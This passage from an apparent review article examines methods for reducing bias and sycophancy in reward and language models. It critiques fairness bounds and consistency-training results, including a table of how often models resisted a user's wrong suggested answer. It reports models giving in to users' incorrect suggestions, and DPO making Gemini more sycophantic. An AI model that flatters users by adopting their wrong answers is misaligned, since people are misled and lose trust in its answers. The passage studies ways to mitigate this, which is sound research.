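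Bias can also fall because a model has become less useful. On film reviews, the conditional penalty cut the average bias towards particular topics by about two-thirds, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned those topics fell from 74% to 58%, not far above guessing. The unconditional penalty removed less of the bias and raised accuracy to 88%.

Another approach is to train the reward model on edited answers. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use pairs that differ in a real quality, such as factual accuracy, to teach the model what should change the reward. They label pairs that differ mainly in irrelevant ways as ties, to teach the model to ignore those differences. The model's behaviour on new pairs still has to be measured. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting a single bias can shift optimisation pressure to others,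 so those measurements need to cover more than the bias the developer set out to remove.

### A fairness bound for reward models

In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) offer theorems as well as measurements, but the theorems concern differences between groups. For each group, they average the probability that the reward model assigns to the answer people preferred. Demographic parity requires these averages to be nearly equal. Their version of counterfactual fairness requires the averages to be nearly equal among people who share a permitted attribute, such as age. Neither condition compares two versions of one prompt, so a reward model could meet both and still change its score whenever the gender in a prompt changed.

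Their first result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the unfairness exceeds the chosen tolerance by at most

ρ + Õ(R/√T) + O(√(log(1/δ)/n_min)).

Here ρ is the error left in each round of training, T is the number of rounds, R caps the weight on the fairness penalties, and n_min is the size of the smallest group. More computation reduces the first two terms and more data reduces the third. The notation omits constants, so the bound doesn't give a figure for a particular model. The proof averages the models from all the rounds and relies on convexity to show that the average is fair. Neural networks are not convex in general, so the proof doesn't cover the reward models that Choi and colleagues trained.

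A second bound concerns the language model after reinforcement learning. If Δ is the largest disparity between groups, then

Δ(π) ≤ Δ(π_ref) + √(2 D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)),

where π_ref is the model before training, π is the model afterwards, and D_KL measures how far training moved its answers. This limits how much worse the disparity can get. It depends only on the distance moved, so it holds equally for a fair reward and an unfair one. It also weakens quickly. At D_KL = 0.5 the added term is 1, which allows any disparity at all.

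If Δ compares rates within groups, the divergence must also be measured within each group. Suppose a group makes up 1% of prompts, and training raises its share of favourable yes-or-no answers from 50% to 100% while leaving every other group at 50%. The average divergence over all prompts is about 0.007, so the formula limits the increase in disparity to 0.12, but the actual increase is 0.5.

A third theorem states that a fair reward produces a language model at least as fair as an ordinary reward would, up to the slack in the first bound. Choi and colleagues' argument for it relies on the fact that raising an answer's reward makes the answer more likely. That fact alone does not connect the reward model's fairness, which concerns how well it ranks existing answers, to the language model's fairness, which concerns the answers it writes.

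Their main experiments used the reward model to choose between multiple-choice options or to pick the best of ten sampled answers, so they did not test this transfer through reinforcement learning. On BBQ questions without enough information to answer, the demographic parity version lowered Gemma-2-2b's bias score from 14.7 to 6.8, with almost no change in accuracy. The counterfactual fairness version lowered it to 10.6.

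### Training a model to match its own answer

Some irrelevant details can be deleted to produce a clean version of the prompt. If a user writes "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before a multiple-choice question, the clean prompt is the question without that remark. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) use the model's response to the clean prompt as the training target for the prompt with the remark.

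The paper compares two ways of doing this. Output training fine-tunes the model to give the same response with the remark as it gave without it. Activation training instead pushes the model's internal activations on the text after the remark towards its activations on the same text when the remark is absent. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested. The last column is for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer in each pair over the other.

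| Model | Before training | Output training | Activation training | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 |

Both consistency methods kept accuracy on the ordinary questions within 2.5 points of its original level. Using fresh answers as training targets was important. Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when Irpan and colleagues trained it on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

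These are measurements too, and they don't measure invariance exactly. A model that ignored the remark would still sometimes choose the suggested answer by mistake. A model that switched from the right answer to a wrong answer other than the suggested one would count as a success. An invariance test would compare each answer with the model's answer to the clean prompt. Even perfect activation training would not guarantee invariance, because the model can still attend to the remark while it writes its response.

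*Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization* (Nam and Demszky, 2026) uses DPO to train a model to ignore irrelevant social information, with the model's own reasoning on the clean prompt as the preferred response. Irpan and colleagues found that DPO gave the best result for the smallest Gemma model but made Gemini more likely to follow the user's wrong suggestion, so such a method needs testing on each model.

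Consistency training also assumes that the clean response is good. If that response is wrong, the model learns to give the same wrong answer to the altered prompt. Irpan and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much of its prompt. When prompts differ in race or gender, it may be unclear which one is clean. If the answer to the male prompt were the target for the female prompt, training would copy any flaw in that answer, and close matching would again penalise a harmless change of pronoun.
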